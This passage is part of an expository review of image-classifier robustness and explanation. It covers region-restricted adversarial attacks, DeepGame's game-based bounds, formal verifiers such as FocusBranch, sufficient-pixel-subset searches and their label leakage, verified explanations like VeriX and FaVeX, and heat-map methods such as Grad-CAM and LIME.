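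They then tried to reverse the errors by taking gradient steps over the whole picture. These steps often changed the picture at least as much outside the patch as inside it, and sometimes barely touched the patch. The gradient therefore failed to pick out the patch, even though it was the only part that had changed.

*Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker change both foreground and background but allows much more noise in the background, where people are less likely to find it suspicious. A model that predicts where people will look divides each photograph into the two regions. At every step, the attack updates each region's perturbation separately, brings it back within that region's limit and combines the two. An optional term discourages changes likely to draw attention to the background.

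The attack targeted a ResNet34 network adversarially trained against perturbations of L2 length 2. With limits of 2 on the foreground and 20 on the background, it reduced the network's accuracy on 100 test photographs to below 10%. If the background covers half the picture, a length of 20 comes to about 0.07 per value, or 19 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The background limit is ten times the length used in training, so the network's failure isn't surprising. Because both regions changed together, the result doesn't show whether changing the background alone would have been enough.

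### How DeepGame bounds the radius from both sides

None of these attacks provides a lower bound. Wu and colleagues wrote DeepGame to compute both bounds, for whole pictures and for regions.

The program starts by dividing the picture into regions. It can rank the pixel values by how strongly the classifier's output responds to them, then cut the ranking into groups. It can also use SIFT, an older computer-vision method that finds distinctive points in a picture without using a classifier, or form superpixels, which are clusters of nearby pixels with similar colours.

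DeepGame then estimates a quantity that Wu and colleagues call feature robustness. In its simpler version, this is the largest of the region radii:

$$\mathrm{FR}(x)=\max_{S}\ r_S(x)=\max_{S}\ \min_{\delta\ \text{within}\ S}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)$$

In the cat photograph, the grass has the largest radius, so the feature robustness is five pixels. An attacker who may change seven pixels can succeed in any of the four regions, but one who may change only four can succeed in every region except the grass. Wu and colleagues call adversarial examples "controllable" in the second case, because restricting the attacker to the grass would prevent them.

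A defender can use this measure to judge whether any part of the picture is safe to leave open to attack. Finding out what the classifier relies on means looking instead at the least robust regions, which here are the sky and the cat, at 3 pixels each. The maximum doesn't show how robust those regions are, because it would still be 5 if changing one pixel in the sky were enough to change the decision. The bounds on the individual regions, which DeepGame computes on the way to the maximum, are the useful results for this purpose.

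The program treats the search for the maximum as a turn-based game between two players. Player I picks a region, and Player II raises or lowers one value in that region by a fixed step $\tau$. They repeat this on the altered picture until the label changes or the perturbation exceeds a preset limit. The score is the distance between the final picture and the original. Player II always aims for a low score. If Player I also aims for a low score, they cooperate to find the smallest perturbation anywhere in the image, and the score is the whole-image radius. If Player I aims for a high score, the result is the feature robustness.

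In the full version of the game, Player I may pick a different region on every turn. The final perturbation can therefore extend over several regions, so the score is not strictly a region radius. The score is still at least the largest region radius, because Player I can choose the most robust region on every turn.

### The grid and its error

Because every move has the same size, the players can reach only images on a finite grid. An adversarial example might lie between grid points, so Wu and colleagues need a limit on how fast the network's output can change. They assume that each class $c$ has a Lipschitz constant $\hbar_c$, meaning a perturbation of size $s$ never changes the confidence in that class by more than $\hbar_c s$.

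Under L2, a cell of the grid has a diagonal of $\sqrt n\,\tau$, where $n$ is the number of values in the picture. Every picture within the search limit lies no more than half a diagonal from some grid point. If the margin at each grid point is too large to vanish over that distance, no change of label can occur unnoticed inside a cell. For a grid point $x'$ with label $c$, the condition is

$$\tfrac12\sqrt n\,\tau\ \max_{c'\neq c}\,(\hbar_c+\hbar_{c'})\ \le\ g(x',c)$$

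where $g$ is the margin. When this holds everywhere on the grid, the smallest adversarial perturbation on the grid exceeds the true smallest one by at most half a diagonal. The same error bound applies to feature robustness.

Suppose the two constants add up to 10 and the smallest margin on the grid is 0.5. Half the diagonal of a grid cell can then be at most 0.05. An MNIST picture has 784 values, so the grid step can be at most 0.0036, slightly less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need a step of about 0.00026, roughly fourteen times smaller. The step may have to be far smaller still, because the condition applies to every grid point within the search limit and the margin approaches zero near a decision boundary. The guarantee also doesn't cover L0, the norm used in the cat example.

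### Searching the game tree

Even the finite game is too large for any computer to play out in full, because the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of input values. Wu and colleagues estimate the full tree's size at roughly $1000^{20}$ for small images and $50{,}000^{100}$ for ImageNet photographs. DeepGame therefore explores only parts of the tree, using a different method for each bound.

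The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to find upper bounds. It plays random games to the end, records the distance to each adversarial example it finds, and plays more of its later games in the branches that look promising. The distance to any adversarial example within one region is an upper bound on that region's radius. Once each region has such a bound, the largest of these bounds is an upper bound on the largest region radius.

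DeepGame computes lower bounds on feature robustness with alpha-beta pruning, a technique also used in chess programs. It searches the possible moves to a given depth, skipping branches that cannot affect the outcome. If no sequence of moves up to that depth forces a change of label, the program can raise the lower bound and search one level deeper. For whole images, DeepGame instead uses A* search, guided by the margin divided by the sum of the Lipschitz constants. This quotient never overestimates the distance to an adversarial example. In the example above, it would be 0.5/10, or 0.05.

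### Results from DeepGame

Wu and colleagues demonstrate the region game on a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, divided into ten regions. The first round of search gave an upper bound of 2.38 in L2 distance, which fell to 1.94 and then 1.75 as the program found shorter attacks on the regions that had seemed most robust. All ten regions are fragile with a budget above 1.75, but at least one is still safe at 0.48. In three regions, changing one colour value of a single pixel was enough to alter the label.

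Those three regions ranked among the highest by sensitivity, and the highest-ranked regions roughly trace the ship's outline. The program had formed the regions by grouping the values to which the classifier was most sensitive, so the top groups were likely to be fragile whatever they depicted, and their fragility alone does not show that the classifier relies on the ship. Their resemblance to a ship is informative, but it comes from the sensitivity ranking, not the game. Regions defined by superpixels or by the ship's outline would provide a more independent test.

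On a picture of a 70 speed-limit sign, changing a single pixel in any one of five regions was enough to change the classifier's decision, but in at least one of the ten regions no attack within the preset limit succeeded. Wu and colleagues credit this finding to the Monte Carlo search. That search can prove a region safe only after it has covered the entire tree. Unless it did so here, the finding is weaker evidence than a lower bound from alpha-beta pruning.

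The bounds can be far apart. For an MNIST image of the digit 4, the upper bound on the whole-image radius was 2.84, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012. Each round of the Monte Carlo search typically took minutes, while rounds for the lower bound went from taking minutes to taking hours as the tree expanded. When Wu and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and increased the number of regions that could change from two to ten, the gap widened. The program should therefore bound the radius of a small region more tightly than that of the whole image with the same amount of computation.

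For larger inputs, upper bounds are much easier to obtain. Wu and colleagues also attacked the winning network from a traffic-light recognition contest, which takes 37,632 input values. They took 500 images that the network hadn't classified as green and made it classify all of them as green by changing an average of about three values per image. These were whole-image attacks under L0, so they didn't prove that fewer changes would have failed.

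### Verifiers in 2026

Most current verifiers calculate bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer, for a whole set of pictures instead of checking a grid of pictures one by one. The last step gives a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, no picture in the set changes the label. The same verifiers can test a region if the user lets the values inside it vary and fixes all the others.

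These limits are often too loose to prove anything at first. Suppose someone may brighten or darken a patch of grass by an amount $t$ between −0.5 and 0.5. One unit outputs $\max(0,t)$, another outputs $\max(0,-t)$, and the margin is 0.8 minus their sum. The true margin is therefore $0.8-|t|$, which is at least 0.3. But a verifier that treats the units separately allows both to reach 0.5 at once, so it can guarantee only a margin of −0.2. Splitting the problem into $t\ge 0$ and $t\le 0$ fixes this. In each half one of the units is zero, so the guaranteed margin is 0.3 and the proof succeeds. Repeated splitting like this is called branch and bound.

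*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes programs that work this way. Bright, from the University of Kent, combines branch and bound with limits calculated on graphics processors, and can pass some of the work to an exact optimisation solver. Another entrant, CORA, also uses graphics processors, and computes a single convex shape that encloses all the outputs a set of inputs can produce.

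L0 proofs are harder because the attacker also chooses which pixels to change. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 trillion different sets of five. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier verifiers reduced the number of checks by proving whole blocks of pixels safe. Such a verifier lets every pixel in a block take any value while the rest of the picture stays fixed. If the label can't change, every set of five pixels inside that block is safe. The verifier covers the picture with overlapping blocks so that each set of five lies in at least one, and it splits any block whose proof fails.

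Each of these block proofs shows that a region, the block, has an infinite radius under every norm. The verifiers choose blocks to cover combinations of pixels efficiently rather than to follow an object's outline. The same calculation would work for a patch of sky, although a larger region is harder to prove safe.

FocusBranch, the program by Deng and colleagues, also considers cases in which only some of the changed pixels lie inside a chosen set. With a budget of four pixels, one case might require that no more than two of them lie outside a given group. To bound how far the changes could reduce the margin, the program replaces the network with a linear approximation that never overstates the margin, and estimates the most that each pixel could subtract from it. It adds up the two largest amounts inside the group and the two largest among all the remaining pixels. If the margin stays positive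 after this total is subtracted, the program has ruled out a changed decision in that case. Otherwise it shrinks the group or requires a further pixel to be among those changed. An exact solver handles the cases that the program can't divide any further.

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks, with budgets of three to six pixels. They left out images already known to have a successful attack within the budget. FocusBranch proved 2,799 of the remaining 3,189 cases, or 87.8%. At five pixels it proved 641 of 740, while the best earlier tool proved 375. Success depended heavily on the budget. For one network that classifies clothing images, FocusBranch proved all 68 cases at three pixels but only 4 of 47 at six.

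These networks are small by current standards. The largest has 34,688 units, whereas Inception v3 has several million. Deng and colleagues tested the largest network on only ten images, with a budget of three pixels, and the program succeeded on eight of the nine that the network had classified correctly. The only colour photographs they used were ten from CIFAR-10, also with a budget of three pixels. After they removed the cases with known attacks, five remained, and the program proved four of them.

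Deng and colleagues allowed the changed pixels to be anywhere in the picture, so when FocusBranch proves that no five pixels can alter the label, every region of that picture has an L0 radius of at least six. Restricting the changes to one region would leave far fewer combinations to check. A region covering a quarter of a 28 by 28 picture has 196 pixels and about 2.3 billion sets of five, roughly a thousandth of the number for the whole picture.

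## Which pixels are enough on their own to produce the decision?

A region radius measures sensitivity, so it doesn't show whether the region alone is enough to produce the label. Testing one chosen region is easy, but finding a small sufficient set of pixels is much harder. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 by 32 pixels, yet there are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 of them, about 5%.

### Masking pixels one by one

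Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used a greedy search that they had published the year before. It finds what they call a sufficient input subset:

1. Record the class that the network predicts for the whole picture.
2. Try masking each remaining pixel in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss reduces confidence in that class least.
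3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, keeping a record of the order.
4. Among the sets of pixels left along the way, take the last one that still reached a chosen confidence, such as 99%.

If 27 pixels give 99.4% confidence, 26 give 99.1%, and no smaller set tried by the search reaches 99%, the subset is those 26 pixels. Masked pixels are set to the dataset's average colour. The search never reverses a choice, so it may miss a smaller sufficient set.

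The search takes about 525,000 runs of the network for each CIFAR-10 picture, which Carter and colleagues completed in 30 to 60 seconds. Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, and the same search would need about 4 billion runs for each, so they wrote a faster version that uses gradients. A single gradient calculation estimates how masking each pixel would change the confidence. The program masks the 100 pixels that should lower the confidence least when masked, then recalculates. This takes about 900 gradient calculations per picture, and a batch of 32 pictures took one to two minutes.

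The estimate can be wrong because masking a pixel is a large change. The program runs the network on the final set to confirm that it reaches the threshold, so an error in the estimate can only make the set larger than necessary.

### Confident decisions from a few pixels

Carter and colleagues tested ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For pictures that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, the average subset that kept this confidence contained 22 to 26 pixels, or 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture. Most of these subsets look like scattered coloured dots.

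Carter and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pixels in each test picture that survived the search longest. ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full ones. Four people shown 100 of the reduced pictures averaged 19.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Their average rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. The researchers call the networks' behaviour "overinterpretation", meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where there is nothing meaningful to see.

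Adversarial training doesn't seem to prevent this. An adversarially trained network also gave confident answers on sparse subsets of pixels that looked meaningless, although the paper shows this with examples and doesn't report the subsets' average size.

On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of a picture's pixels to reach 90% confidence. By class, the average ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" (a tall fur hat) to 40.0% for "English foxhound". These pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 random pictures, the selected pixels clustered near the border, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds.

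### How surprising is 94.8%?

The search keeps whichever pixels preserve the network's own answer, right or wrong. If it succeeded on every picture, accuracy on the subsets would equal accuracy on the full pictures. The 94.8% therefore measures how well the search works, and doesn't show that 5% of the pixels normally determine the decision.

Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples because the remaining pixels are unaltered. But replacing the other 95% with a flat colour is a very large alteration, and the search tailors the choice of pixels to one particular network. On average, the three networks were 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident in their predicted class on the subsets than on the full images.

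The subsets also work poorly on other networks. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's subsets to a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, it classified only 25.8% correctly. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. These scores are much closer to the volunteers' 19.2% than to 94.8%. Much of the gap between people and networks therefore comes from testing a network on pixels chosen specifically for it. (The comparison is rough, since the volunteers saw subsets from earlier versions of the networks, and only for pictures that those versions had classified correctly and confidently.)

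Masked pictures are also unlike any the networks were trained on. With a random 5% of the pixels, all three networks scored about 10%, no better than guessing. New networks trained on random 5% subsets of the pixels reached 50% to 54%, so the random pixels held useful information that the original networks couldn't use, probably because the pictures were too different from their training images. For the same reason, high confidence on a masked picture is weak evidence about how a network classifies ordinary photographs.

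### Does the choice of pixels give away the answer?

Carter and colleagues also claim that the sparse subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training picture and tested them on the selected 5% of each test picture. A new ResNet18 scored 95.0%, almost as much as one trained and tested on full pictures.

However, an existing network selected the test pixels after seeing the whole test picture, so its choice of pixels can reveal its answer to the new network. In an extreme case, a selector could keep the first pixel of every aeroplane picture, the second pixel of every car picture, and so on. The new network would then identify the class from the pixel's position and ignore its colour.

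*Hide&Seek* (2026) credits Jethani and colleagues (2021) with first identifying this problem, in systems that train a selector and a classifier together. They proved that the selector can encode the class in its choice of inputs whenever there are at least as many inputs as classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,024 pixels and ten classes. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a general definition. A selector is free of label leakage if

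$$p(y\mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose }S)=p(y\mid x_S)$$

where $y$ is the label and $x_S$ the values of the selected pixels. In words, someone who already knows those values should learn nothing more about the label from the fact that the selector chose them. Leakage can involve colours as well as positions. If a selector keeps blue pixels whenever it believes the picture shows a ship, a subset that is entirely blue reveals that belief, even if the full picture has plenty of brown.

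Carter and colleagues didn't train their selector to send signals, so any leakage would be a by-product of the search. As a precaution, they also selected pixels for the class the network predicted instead of the true class, which prevents the true label from leaking directly when the network is wrong. But *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that selecting for the predicted class can leak the prediction itself and make that class look more likely than it is. Since the ResNet18 was right about 95% of the time, its prediction is nearly as useful as the label.

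As a control, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on pixels that a different type of network had selected. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Pixels available | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| 5% selected by a ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| 5% selected by a ResNet18 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| 5% selected by a VGG16 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
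| Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

They conclude that the subsets aren't specific to one type of network. The results support this, but they also suggest that the choice of pixels leaks information about the selecting network's answer. Accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, rather than which one learned from them. A ResNet20 is more accurate with the 5% of pixels chosen by a ResNet18 than with the whole image. Most likely, the ResNet20 has learned to infer the ResNet18's answer from its choice of pixels. A network that hasn't been trained on these subsets can't do this, which fits the low scores when existing networks classified each other's subsets.

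The random subsets, which can't leak anything, show that an arbitrary 5% of the pixels is enough for about half of the test pictures. They don't show how much of the rise from about 51% to 95% comes from better pixels and how much from leakage, because selecting pixels changes both. Keeping the same well-chosen positions in every picture would be one way to separate the two effects. Training a network on the positions without the colours would also reveal part of the leakage.

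Carter and colleagues also tested their new networks on full pictures. Networks trained on random pixels scored higher than those trained on selected pixels for ResNet18 (26.1% vs. 20.9%) and ResNet20 (38.7% vs. 21.0%), but lower for VGG16 (25.7% vs. 41.6%). They caution that full pictures differ from what these networks were trained on, just as masked pictures do for ordinary networks. Still, if the selected pixels taught the networks the patterns that ordinary networks use, one might expect training on them to beat training on random pixels more consistently.

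On ImageNet, the selection matters much less. New Inception v3 networks scored 71.4% when trained and tested on a selected 10% of the pixels, and 64.5% on a random 10%. A tenth of a 299 by 299 image has about as many pixels as a 95 by 95 thumbnail, which is enough to recognise most objects. When a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes, the random pixels did better, at 85.4% against 83.7%. This may be because selecting pixels for a single predicted class discards the evidence for other plausible classes.

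### Do the subsets show reliance on the border?

The location of the selected pixels also depends on the search. On CIFAR-10, the pixels that the original search selected for ResNet20 clustered strongly along the bottom edge. Carter and colleagues suspected that this happened because masking any of several pixels could have the same effect, and the program always chose among tied pixels in the same order. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties and repeated the search on 1,000 pictures, the selected pixels lay mostly near the centre.

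The gradient version of the search, which Carter and colleagues used for ImageNet, also produced subsets concentrated near the image border on CIFAR-10. They reply, correctly, that both searches find sets that reach the threshold, so both maps are right about what is sufficient. But one sufficient set near the border doesn't rule out another on the object. The border maps show that Inception v3 can reach 90% confidence from those pixels when everything else is grey, not that the border is necessary in an ordinary photograph.

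### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues found two ways to make the subsets larger. One is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several separately trained networks. A set of pixels that is enough for one network is rarely enough for the others, so an ensemble needs more of the image. An ensemble of five ResNet18s also reached 96.1% accuracy, about one percentage point above a single network.

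The other is input dropout, which blanks a random 20% of the pixels in every picture during training and testing. For ResNet18, it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones from 75.1% to 80.4%. Carter and colleagues suggest that dropping pixels at random disrupts the sparse patterns.

They treat larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, partly because people classify larger subsets more accurately. Subsets were also larger for correctly classified pictures than for misclassified ones. But subset size partly reflects how confident a network is in general. When they rescaled the networks' confidences to match their actual accuracy, the average ResNet18 subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture, even though rescaling can't change which class the network chooses. An ensemble whose members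 disagree may also be less confident. The better accuracy on corrupted pictures is firmer evidence that input dropout helps, though it doesn't show that the network now relies less on the background and more on the object.

### Replacing the mask with a proof

A second line of research avoids both the flat fill colour and the reliance on a single masked picture. A set of pixels $A$ is sufficient in this sense if the label stays the same whatever happens to the other pixels, as long as none of them changes by more than $\varepsilon$:

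$$C(x')=C(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad x'_i=x_i\ \text{for } i\in A\ \text{ and }\ |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for } i\notin A$$

Equivalently, the region outside $A$ has an L-infinity radius greater than $\varepsilon$. The set $A$ is minimal if also letting any one of its pixels vary could change the label.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a program that finds such sets by calling a verifier repeatedly. The program starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them in some order. For each pixel, it uses the verifier to check whether the label can change if this pixel and all those already freed vary by up to $\varepsilon$. If the verifier proves that the label can't change, the pixel stays free. Otherwise the program fixes the pixel at its original value again and adds it to the final set, called the explanation.

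In an example with nine pixels, the verifier proves that pixel 1 is safe to free, then pixels 1 and 2 together, then 1, 2 and 3. When pixel 4 is added, the verifier finds a picture with a different label, so pixel 4 must stay fixed. The same happens with pixels 5 and 8, while 6, 7 and 9 are safe to free along with the first three. The explanation is the set of fixed pixels, 4, 5 and 8. Each comes with an altered picture that shows how freeing it can change the label.

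A verified explanation can reasonably include background pixels. For a handwritten "2", VeriX fixed the stroke and some of the blank pixels around it. Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest that filling in the blank areas on the left and in the middle might turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". The classifier is therefore right to depend on those areas being blank.

Pixel sets that pass the masking test usually fail this one. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) ran the original sufficient-input-subset search on 100 pictures from each of three datasets and checked the results with a verifier. Only 22% of the subsets were provably sufficient on MNIST, 6% on GTSRB (traffic-sign photographs) and none on CIFAR-10. The search guarantees high confidence only when the other pixels have one particular colour, whereas an attacker can choose whichever small changes do the most damage.

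However, the proof isn't stronger in every respect. With a small $\varepsilon$, the other pixels still show almost the original picture, so the network's decision doesn't depend on the explanation alone. The explanation is closer to a measure of sensitivity, since it lists the pixels that must stay fixed to guarantee that the label won't change. The proof would show that these pixels are sufficient regardless of the rest of the picture only if it allowed the other pixels to take any value from black to white.

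### How the order and the size of change affect the explanation

The same picture can have several minimal explanations. Suppose a linear classifier relies on four pixels, one on a cow with weight 6 and three in the grass with weights 3, 2 and 1, and the margin is 0.65. Under L-infinity, changing a group of pixels can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon$ times the group's total weight. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the program can therefore let pixels vary without changing the decision as long as their weights add up to less than 6.5. It can free the cow pixel or all three grass pixels, but not the cow pixel together with any grass pixel, so the cow pixel alone is one minimal explanation and the three grass pixels are another.

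If it starts with the heaviest pixel, it frees the cow pixel and cannot free any others, because even the lightest grass pixel would bring the total to 7. This leaves the three grass pixels as the explanation. If it starts with the lightest, it frees all three grass pixels, for a total of 6, and the explanation is the cow pixel. Both explanations are minimal and correct, but they share no pixels. A reader might conclude that the classifier depends on the grass after seeing only the first explanation, or that it ignores the grass after seeing only the second.

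| $\varepsilon$ | Fixed pixels, heaviest tried first | Fixed pixels, lightest tried first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | none |
| 0.1 | all three in the grass | the cow pixel |
| 0.2 | the cow pixel and grass pixels 2 and 1 | the cow pixel and grass pixel 3 |

(The grass pixels are labelled by weight.) At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no allowed change to the picture alters the decision, so the explanation is empty. The classifier may still rely on parts of the picture, but these changes are too small to reveal which ones. As $\varepsilon$ grows, more pixels have to stay fixed to preserve the decision, until the explanation is the entire picture.

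As with regions, pixels that are safe separately may not be safe together: at 0.1, freeing all four could lower the margin by 1.2.

For a linear classifier with only one rival class, the smallest explanation can be found by trying to leave out the pixels with the least effect on the decision first. No simple rule guarantees this for neural networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding the smallest sufficient set can take a number of verifier calls that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It gives an efficient method for models that pass each input through its own small network and add up the results. The method doesn't apply to an ordinary image classifier, which combines pixels from its first layer onwards.

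Programs for ordinary networks therefore rely on heuristics to order the pixels, usually trying those that seem least sensitive first. The order can greatly affect how many pixels stay fixed. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared several orders using the same small traffic-sign network, pictures and $\varepsilon$. VeriX's order left an average of 737 pixels fixed, while an order based on a verifier's lower bound for the margin when each pixel varies alone left 352.

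### Larger networks and faster proofs

The basic loop calls the verifier once per pixel, and each call can take a long time. Later programs make fewer calls or make each one faster. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, which tries to free large groups of pixels at once and splits a group in half when its proof fails.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues shrink the network instead. Their program merges units that behave similarly and calculates how much error the merging could introduce. If the program proves that the label cannot change in the small network, even allowing for this error, then it cannot change in the original, and the pixel can stay free. If the proof fails, the program looks for an altered picture that changes the label and tests it on the original network. If the original still gives the correct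 label, the merging caused the failure, so the program restores some of the merged units and tries again.

This cut the average time per picture from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 31 to 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on the traffic signs. The method also gives smaller explanations when time is short. After 100 seconds on MNIST, an average of 204 pixels were still fixed, compared with 409 for the standard loop.

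FaVeX, De Palma and colleagues' program, begins with groups of pixels and switches to single ones as soon as it reaches a pixel it can't free. If an attack on the previous set of free pixels came close to changing the label, FaVeX starts the next call from that altered picture and varies only the newly freed pixel. On a traffic-sign network with 100 units, an explanation took 30 seconds, compared with 688 for the basic loop and 477 for the group-splitting method. The gains were smaller on larger networks. The table shows FaVeX's results on MNIST pictures, which have 784 pixels.

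| Units in the network | $\varepsilon$ | Pixels in the explanation | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The two largest networks were specially trained to make proofs easier, and the largest was tested on only three pictures. Its explanations cover 58% of each picture on average, too much to show which parts matter most.

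Many of those pixels are there because the verifier ran out of time. VeriX's loop fixes a pixel whenever it has no proof, even if the pixel may be harmless. With a limit of 60 seconds per call, the standard loop found no label-changing picture at all for the largest network, so every pixel in its explanations was there by default. De Palma and colleagues instead put undecided pixels in a separate group and let them go on varying while the program tests the rest. Attacks then have more freedom and succeed more often. On MNIST, 207 of the 457 pixels came with an altered picture that changed the label, and 249 remained undecided. (The averages are rounded.)

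They regard the 207 as the more important pixels. This is a reasonable ranking, but it doesn't prove that each one matters. The altered pictures may also change undecided pixels, which might have been able to change the label without the new pixel.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a fixed order in the main stage of the search. It calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could lower the margin over each rival class. It then frees a batch of pixels whose combined effect is too small to change the label, much as in the linear example but with a separate budget for each rival. To keep the limits tight, it first assumes that only a certain number of pixels can vary at once. After freeing a batch, it recalculates the limits and looks for more pixels to free. VeriX+ can then check the pixels that remain.

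Compared with VeriX+ alone, the combined method reduced the average explanation from 160 to 114 pixels and the time from 57 to 34 seconds on a small convolutional network for MNIST. It gave smaller explanations on three of the four networks in the main comparison. On the fourth, a traffic-sign network, explanations grew from 313 to 333 pixels, but the time fell from 56 to 9 seconds.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tested ResNet-2B, a compact residual network for CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon=2/255$. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. Calculating the limits once freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while recalculating them repeatedly freed 476 and took 32 minutes on average. For the complete procedure, they report an average of only 241 freed pixels. The final stage can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different pictures. By either average, more than half of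 the picture stays fixed, and these explanations aren't guaranteed to be minimal for the network itself.

Someone who only wants to know about the background can skip the search and so avoid the problem of order. A single verifier call on the whole background can determine whether the object is sufficient in this sense, but the call is difficult because so many pixels vary at once.

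## Do heat maps and attention maps show what a classifier relies on?

A heat map usually takes much less computation than a sufficient set of pixels. It scores each pixel or patch by its importance to the classifier's answer and displays the scores as colours over the picture. The techniques for computing these scores, called attribution or saliency methods, measure different things, so two maps of the same decision can disagree without either containing an error.

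### Five ways to make a map

Let $S(x)$ be a network's score for one class on picture $x$. The simplest map is the input gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. A region radius depends on the margin between two classes, so the gradient that determines it is the margin's, not that of a single class score. If changing a pixel raises the "cow" and "horse" scores equally, the pixel looks important on the map for "cow", even though the margin between the two classes stays the same.

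The gradient can also be zero for a region that matters a lot. Suppose the score is $\min(1,\,c+g)$, where $c$ and $g$ measure how much of the cow and the grass is visible, from 0 to 1. When both are fully visible, the score is at its maximum, so small changes to either have no effect.

Integrated gradients gets round this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline picture $\bar x$, often plain black, to the real one:

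$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\bigl(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a few points on the path. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used 25 points. The entries add up to $S(x)-S(\bar x)$, so the map divides the rise in score among the pixels. In the example, the score rises over the first half of the path and then stays flat, and the cow and the grass each get half of the rise. The map also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, even if the classifier needs it to be black.

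Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer contains a stack of small grids, and each grid records where in the picture a certain learned pattern occurs. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value in cell $(i,j)$ of grid $k$, and each grid has $Z$ cells, the map is

$$L_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\Bigr),\qquad w_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

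Grad-CAM gives a pattern a large weight if strengthening it would raise the class score, and the map is bright where heavily weighted patterns occur. In ResNet50 the map is a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and pixels well outside a cell can affect its value. Grad-CAM therefore estimates how much the patterns at a location contribute to the score. It doesn't measure the sensitivity, sufficiency or necessity of the pixels underneath.

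Occlusion measures how necessary each patch of an image is, on its own, to the classifier's score. A program covers one patch with grey, runs the network again, records how far the score fell, then restores the patch and moves to the next.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides many parts at once:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels.
2. Make many copies with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and record the classifier's probability for the class on each copy.
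3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Pick a small number of superpixels and fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from which of them are visible.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f(z)$ is the probability for copy $z$, $z'$ lists which superpixels are visible (1) or grey (0), $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall. The map shows the superpixels with the largest positive entries in $w$. Each entry is roughly the average effect of revealing that superpixel. Some copies are nearly intact, which tests necessity, and others are nearly blank, which tests sufficiency, so LIME mixes the two.

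For the classifier with the ceiling, the methods give these results. (LIME's figures assume that all four combinations of visible and hidden regions count equally, and that the formula includes a constant.)

| Method | What it measures | Cow | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Effect of a small change | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the rise from the baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | Drop when one region is hidden | 0 | 0 |
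| LIME | Average effect over partly hidden copies | 0.5 | 0.5 |

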